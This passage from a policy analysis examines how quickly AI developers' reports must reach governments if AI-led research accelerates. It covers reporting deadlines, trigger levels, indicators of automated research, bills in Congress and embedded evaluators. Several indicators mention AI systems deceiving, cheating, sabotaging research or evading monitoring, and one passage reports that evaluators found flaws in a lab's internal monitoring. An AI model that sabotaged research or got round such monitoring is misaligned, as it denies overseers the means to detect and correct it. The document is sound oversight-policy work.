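| 7th | 15.2 | 27 days | 5 times | 30 days |
| 9th | 16.8 | 16 days | 9 times | 15 days |
| 15th | 18.6 | 3 days | 44 times | 72 hours |

From about month 8, a quarter is longer than a doubling. California's 15-day deadline is roughly as long as a doubling at about month 17, when the pace reaches ten times its starting level. The 72-hour deadline equals a doubling only at month 18.6, less than two weeks before the model reaches infinite software quality. Chan and colleagues say their equations break down near that point, so the last row isn't evidence that a three-day deadline will ever be too slow.

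The crossing points also depend on r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.9, the top of the range of central estimates, doublings start taking less than a three-month quarter at month 4.5. If r is 1.2, this happens at about month 12. If r is below 1, a doubling never takes less than a quarter.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, examine what happens if an improvement speeds up research only after a fixed delay, for example because a new model has to finish training. With any such delay, however short, growth no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. Solving their equation step by step with a three-month delay and their starting values gives fewer than four doublings in the first 18 months. The next doubling still takes a little over three months, so a quarterly filing would just about keep up. Growth still becomes extremely fast eventually. A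 three-month delay probably understates the speed of progress, since developers can improve an existing model without a new training run, but the result shows how much the late crossing points depend on instant feedback.

### What quarterly filings would show

Suppose a developer's software improves as in the original version of the model. The developer files a report every three months, takes 15 days to prepare each one, and states how much its software has improved since the previous report. It filed a baseline report in month 0.

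| Quarter ends in month | Growth factor for software quality | Filing arrives in month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 15 | 4.2 | 15.5 |
| 18 | 35 | 18.5 |

With steady growth, the factor would stay at about 1.6. Slight signs of acceleration appear in the second filing, and it is fairly clear by the third, more than seven months before progress reaches ten times its starting pace. Quarterly filings would therefore be quick enough for the early part of an explosion.

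The filings would be useless for the end of this period. The one that arrives in month 15.5 would be the latest available until month 18.5. By then, software quality would have grown about 200-fold since the end of the quarter that filing covered. The pace would also have passed the tenfold mark during that time, with no filing to show it.

Real data would be much less tidy. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer, who sees every improvement as it happens, could distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. The observer also knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be. If progress consists of many 1% improvements, the observer needs 6.6 months on average, which leaves about ten months before the equation fails. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs 17.3 months, which leaves less than two. Their timescale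 differs slightly from the one above, and they present the figures as illustrations rather than forecasts. Officials would know far less than this observer, so the third filing is an optimistic date for detection if progress comes in large steps.

Whether the filings could help detect the start of an explosion also depends on what they contain. Time horizons are too noisy for this purpose. Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvements in algorithmic efficiency. California doesn't require either measure in its quarterly summaries.

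Anthropic's experience this year shows why the underlying figures matter more than a company's conclusions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans stronger security and monitoring for when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it didn't believe it had reached that point. METR reviewed the public report and a private version, and later concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had also found the February report's conclusion on automated research inadequately supported.

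METR dates the start of the faster trend to about October 2025. A quarterly filing in April 2026 could have included six months of the relevant test scores, but those might not have been enough to establish the speed-up. Even with a year of data, METR's 95% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and half as much data would have made it wider. The filing would also have needed to cover unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. At that rate, a company can train a model and replace it internally between two filings.

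METR's own assessment was no faster than a quarterly filing. According to Infobae, METR had access from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November, 85 days after the work began. Access to internal data let METR correct the company's account, but an in-depth review on this scale couldn't keep up with the last months of an explosion either.

### When informal contacts are faster

One objection to all these comparisons is that companies and officials talk to each other. If a developer phones the White House on the day it finds something alarming, the legal deadline doesn't affect how soon the government finds out.

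Something close to this has happened. The White House knew of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack within about three days of the company's discovery, and OpenAI volunteered its warning about Astra. But OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

The difference probably arose because Hugging Face had already made its attack public, while almost nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Australian one. Informal contacts are likely to be faster than a deadline when the company already knows whom to call and either wants help or has news that will come out anyway. They are less reliable for embarrassing discoveries and for governments that have little contact with the developer. A deadline could save weeks in those cases and does little harm in the others. It could delay the first call if lawyers insist on checking everything that might count as a formal report,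 but a law could avoid this by accepting a short initial notice.

Informal contact is also a poor way to follow a trend, because when progress speeds up gradually, there is no particular day that prompts a phone call. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. Anthropic voluntarily invited METR in to address this. But Anthropic also decided what the public could see, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a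 government office that can keep it confidential.

One of the clearest warnings this autumn came in a formal filing for investors. Cotra reports that Anthropic's registration document for its planned stock-market listing said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it.

### When officials need months to respond

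The other objection is that officials are too slow for a faster report to help. Suppose utilities need 180 days to repair their systems after an official orders it. With a 15-day reporting delay, they finish 237 days after the ability first appeared, when time horizons that double every 89 days have grown 6.3-fold. With a three-day delay, they finish after 225 days, only 5% sooner, and time horizons have grown 5.8-fold.

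The objection is mostly right when the response to a new capability is slow. It is wrong about ongoing incidents, because each day saved means one less day of damage. It also fails when officials can act quickly, as in the case of Services Australia, which needed only to switch off a portal. If a response takes two days, cutting the reporting delay from 15 days to three reduces the total from 59 days to 47, or by a fifth.

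In an explosion, the time needed to respond determines which kind of report is useful. Assuming that each improvement doubles software quality, Li and colleagues calculate how early a response must start to have a 95% chance of being ready before their equation fails. A 12-month response must start while doublings still take about 5.6 months. The first doubling in Chan and colleagues' model takes only 4.5 months, so a 12-month response that starts when AI systems take over all research would be too late to have that 95% chance. Its chance of not being ready in time would be 14%. That chance would be below 1% if each improvement raised software quality by 10% or less, but the pace of progress would still nearly triple by month 12.

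By the same rule, a three-month response must start by about month 13. A quarterly filing that arrived in month 12.5 and took 12 days to reach the right official would be just in time. A prepared order that takes effect within a week could wait until about month 18.5, but a quarterly filing arriving then would describe software from two weeks earlier, several doublings out of date. Only a report that reached officials within days would still be useful. A government should leave a wide margin before any of these dates, because the rule counts a response as successful if it is ready before the equation fails, and serious harm could come long before that.

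## Setting a deadline that keeps pace

A legislator can set a reporting deadline by working backwards from the response. If utilities must finish repairs before AI models reach a certain level of ability, the report has to arrive early enough for officials to order the repairs and for the utilities to make them. The steps are:

1. Estimate how long the response takes, from an official's decision to the day it has an effect.
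2. Choose an indicator that moves well before the danger arrives and that developers can measure often.
3. Set the trigger below the danger level, to leave room for growth while the report travels and the response takes effect.
4. Set the time limit, starting when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that it has crossed the trigger.
5. Name a recipient who can judge the report and one who can act on it.
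6. Rehearse the whole chain, and replace the estimates with the times measured in the drill.

Step 3 depends on all the delays. If the indicator doubles every D days, and T is the total delay plus the response time:

*trigger level = danger level / 2^(T/D)*

### An illustrative example

The danger level and the stages below are invented. A government wants water utilities to repair their most exposed systems before any model can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work. It requires developers to test their newest checkpoint every 14 days.

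| Stage | Longest time |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting for the next test | 14 days |
| Testing and confirming the result | 7 days |
| Reporting | 3 days |
| Handling | 6 days |
| Repairs | 60 days |
| Total | 90 days |

If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 89 days, it roughly doubles in the 90 days, so the trigger should be about 79 hours. The trigger could be 95 hours if the doubling time is 120 days, but it should be 40 hours if the doubling time is 45 days, as METR's findings at Anthropic might imply. The government can't know the rate in advance, so it should plan for the fastest one it finds plausible and set the trigger at 40 hours.

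If the deadline were 15 days instead of three, the trigger would have to fall from 40 hours to 33. A legislature that can't agree on a short deadline can therefore partly compensate with a lower trigger, though this would produce more reports. Faster repairs would help more. If utilities needed 30 days instead of 60, the trigger could rise to about 63 hours.

Measurement error is a reason to lower the trigger further. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. If the hacking test were equally imprecise, a model that scored 40 hours might really be at 91, so a safe trigger would be about 18 hours. METR already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more this spring, on a broader set of tasks, so a model might reach an 18-hour trigger as soon as the law took effect, in which case the utilities should already be making repairs.

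### Buffers and false alarms

The gap between the trigger and the danger level is a buffer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would pause development. The paper is about a project run by the US government, in which technical teams report to the project's leaders. Its reasoning also applies to companies, because new abilities can appear with little warning there too.

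The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows why the two thresholds should differ. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". If developers reported a risk only once it was imminent, the secretary would have almost no time to check whether they were right.

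In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a further reason to act early. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it, and it is very hard to prove that nobody has kept a copy. Governments therefore have a much better chance of restraining a dangerous model before training ends. Barnett also doubts that officials would recognise when restraint had stopped being feasible, and recommends a conservative approach.

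A low trigger will cause false alarms. Suppose a model is safely below the trigger, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly putting it above. Testing every 14 days then gives a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two positive tests in a row cuts that to about 6% if the errors are independent, but it delays detection of a real crossing by 14 days, in which ability grows by 24% if it doubles every 45 days.

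The government can avoid much of this trade-off by responding differently to the first and second positive tests, because false alarms do far less harm under reporting rules than under pause rules. After one positive test, officials might assign a specialist and warn the utilities to prepare, which does little harm if the result is wrong. They could wait for a second before ordering expensive repairs or pausing a training run.

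Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers also consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Such a limit would make a buffer more dependable. If the law allowed the hacking measure to double at most once every 90 days, a trigger at half the danger level would leave enough time for the 90-day chain, even if the company could otherwise have moved faster. But the limit would be much harder to pass than a reporting rule. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse badly designed controls to slow every developer except a favoured one.

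### Reports triggered by growth

A law could also require a report each time an indicator grows by a set factor, G. If the indicator doubles every D days, the interval between reports would be D × log₂(G) days. With a factor of 1.5, a developer would report every 52 days if the indicator doubled every 89 days, and every 26 days if it doubled every 45. At ten times the 89-day pace, the developer would report about every five days. Legislators wouldn't have to predict how fast AI will improve, or amend the law if their prediction was wrong.

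The companies' own safety frameworks contain precedents. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that OpenAI's framework called for new tests with every doubling of "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold.

Tying reports to progress helps most when progress accelerates. In Chan and colleagues' explosion model, a developer that reported each doubling of software quality would send its first report in month 4.5, later than a developer on a quarterly schedule. But it would send four reports between month 14 and month 17.3, while the quarterly developer would send one.

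Growth triggers are easy to game if the company chooses the measure. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Algorithmic progress alone would therefore double effective compute every 230 days on the lowest estimate and every 62 days on the highest. If each doubling triggered a report, a company that picked the lowest estimate could send fewer than two reports a year instead of about six. The regulator therefore has to set the method, and revise it when models outgrow the tests.

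| Design | Speed | Cost | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar filings | an average wait of half the filing period, however fast AI improves | low | developers may replace a model before they describe it |
| Threshold triggers | days after a test shows that a model has crossed the line | moderate, because developers must test often | nobody listed the ability that matters, or reports stop after the first crossing |
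| Growth triggers | reports become more frequent as progress accelerates | moderate to high, because someone has to maintain a reliable measure | a company chooses a measure that grows slowly |
| Continuous access by evaluators | hours or days, if they can contact officials directly | highest, because each company needs its own specialists | evaluators lack access to important data or hesitate to upset their hosts |

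Combining several reporting triggers would cover most of these weaknesses. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, after set increases in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The regular reports would also show that a developer was still measuring.

### Indicators of automated research

AI-led research is a good subject for early reporting because it may speed up progress in every other capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 indicators. The table lists each indicator with an estimate of how often a company could report it once it had the necessary systems. These estimates are not from the paper.

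| Indicator | What the company would measure | Possible frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research tests | how well models do tasks such as replicating papers | monthly |
| Human and AI comparisons | results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | yearly |
| Oversight exercises | how often monitoring catches a model told to sabotage research | quarterly |
| Misalignment tests | tendencies such as deception, sabotage and cheating | monthly |
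| Compute efficiency | how much less computing power a given result needs | quarterly |
| Staff survey | how much faster researchers think AI makes them | quarterly |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | within days of each decision |
| Researchers' time | hours spent doing research, directing AI and checking its work | weekly |
| Defects | share of AI-produced work with errors, and how long they took to find | quarterly |
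| Subversion incidents | real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | within days, with monthly totals |
| Headcount | number and seniority of researchers, and how far their performance varies | monthly |
| Compute use | how computing power is divided among research activities | weekly |
| Capital share | computing costs as a share of research spending | monthly |
| Permission lists | what AI systems may do, and with how much human approval | at each change |

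The paper singles out four of these for confidential reporting to governments: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and capital share. A company could report all four at least monthly, but it would have to define what counts as a high-stakes decision and build systems that detect subversion.

A monthly report helps only if the trigger is low enough. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. That would be too late for a response as slow as the one in the example. The share of research that Claude led at Anthropic doubled roughly every 33 days between March and August. At that rate, a government that needed 90 days to have its response in place by 50% would have to set the trigger at about 7%. If the share grew steadily, Anthropic passed 7% in June.

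Companies can influence many of these figures without lying. If a law based its trigger on work that AI completes without human review, a company could have an employee glance at each result for a few seconds and approve it. To protect their reputations, researchers may also understate AI's part in important decisions, as the paper points out.

Regulators could make the rule harder to game by comparing indicators that a company can't easily manipulate together. If staff supposedly review everything but their time records show hardly any reviewing, the approvals probably mean little. A sharp increase in the computing power that AI systems use for internal work would be suspicious if the company reported no increase in automation. These comparisons can't prove that a company is gaming the rule, but they can help an auditor decide what to investigate.

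### Disclosures about internal models

Charnock and colleagues focus on the models that companies use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or running training systems. Their disclosures fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities:** test scores, differences from public models, and the share of internal computing that goes to running these models
- **Usage:** the tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews
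- **Safety measures:** monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and results of misalignment tests
- **Governance:** banned uses, who has access, and planned responses to worrying behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues would report the computing share as an average over the previous month, so a monthly report would suit it. Companies could also take the length of unsupervised work and the share of reviewed changes from their logs every month. Governance rules change less often, and a company could report each change when it happens.

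They propose a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. To define a significant change, they cite Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that developers update a report whenever something invalidates its safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough to use. A large capability jump would require a full report, but if little changed in 90 days, the developer would need to do little more than confirm that the old argument still holds. However, the developer writes the safety case, and a vague one would be hard to invalidate.

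Developers may object to the cost. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate it, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the system, since developers already produce much of the material. The Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 proposal works out to 83 hours per quarterly filing for each of 15 companies. If monthly reports took as long to prepare, each company would spend about 1,000 hours a year on them, or half of one employee's working time. Frequent testing could cost far more than the paperwork, especially if it slowed a training run.

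If a company won't provide everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures: the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, how its internal models differ from public ones, its safety measures, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. These are a sensible minimum for judging safety, but only the last would regularly give officials a number to track. A government worried about acceleration should also ask for the computing share.

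### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would require or encourage reporting on AI-led research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits covering recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors with few people involved.

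A smaller House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that federal evaluators could ask companies how much work AI completes without human review and how they estimated it. Participation would remain voluntary, so a company with an alarming figure could decline. The office of Rep. George Whitesides, a sponsor, presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

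Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive of the three. For AI-led research, the reporting interval matters more than the power to block a release. A yearly audit could have missed all of Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26%.

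Critics doubt that the government has the expertise for this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the plan it reviews relies on certified assessors and measures of recursive self-improvement that don't yet exist and will take years to develop. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* opposes setting standards for now, doubting that policymakers could design them. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, House Speaker Mike Johnson has called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology.

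The criticism is strong against detailed safety standards and audits, but weaker against simple reporting. An official needs much less expertise to record what share of computing power goes to automated research than to decide what share is safe. Congress could require a few raw figures first and add audits once there are qualified auditors. Waiting for perfect measures would also deprive researchers of the data they need to develop those measures. In Hyperdimensional's own cautious scenario, noticeably better models arrive every month or two, so dozens could arrive during a wait of a few years.

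### Evaluators inside the company

Beyond reporting, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test AI systems before internal deployment, or placing evaluators inside companies to audit or supervise research. They cite as precedents the US agencies that supervise nuclear plants and national banks. They would reserve the strongest requirements for companies at the frontier of automated research, or above a set level of capability.

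Developers have accepted part of this voluntarily. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development. WLRN reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. The news agency ANI reports that Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

The government and some legislators have since pushed for outside scrutiny too. In late September, Rep. Ro Khanna announced a bill that would embed independent auditors in every frontier lab and have them report directly to a new federal agency. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But an external auditor may visit only occasionally, so meeting that deadline wouldn't necessarily give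 anyone continuous access.

Evaluators with inside access can learn a lot quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's David Rein found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. But evaluators who can inform officials only through published reports may still be slow, as METR was in its 85-day review of Anthropic.

The most serious risk is that sensitive information leaks. Compute data could reveal a company's research strategy, and descriptions of its safeguards could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues also worry that rivals might speed up their own automated research if they learn that a company has moved more computing power to it. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving details to regulators or evaluators through secure channels.

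Another option in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* is to combine figures from the whole industry. That would protect individual companies, but it could hide the jump that officials need to see. If five developers reported equal amounts of automated research, and one then doubled its amount while the others stayed the same, the combined figure would rise by only 20%.

Embedded evaluators are a better compromise, because they can examine sensitive data on company premises and tell the government only that an indicator has crossed its trigger. They need a legal right to do this without the company's permission, since evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access might hesitate to report it. Staffing would be the harder problem, because two evaluators at each of 15 companies would take 30 specialists, whom the companies and government testing institutes would also want to hire.

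### Recipients and drills

For urgent reports, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing from CRITIC, an American system begun in 1959 for sending urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, any government official could write a message, and the National Security Agency alone could send it on. An automated system then delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic.

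A similar system for AI could send a report to the technical specialists and to the official with power to act at the same time. In Australia, news of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and such a system might have saved most of that time. The office that screens the messages would need its own time limit, or it could cause new delays.

Many countries lack even the basic arrangements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. In the United States, the new House caucus on AI safety plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues, but it would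 inform Congress rather than direct the response.

A useful drill would start with an unannounced test report at an awkward hour, such as 2.42 a.m., when OpenAI's Medicare email arrived. Organisers would time each step until an official decided what to do and utilities confirmed that they could start work, then put those times back into the formula. If handling took 12 days instead of the six in the example, and ability doubled every 45 days, the government would have to lower its trigger from 40 hours to about 36 or save six days elsewhere in the process.
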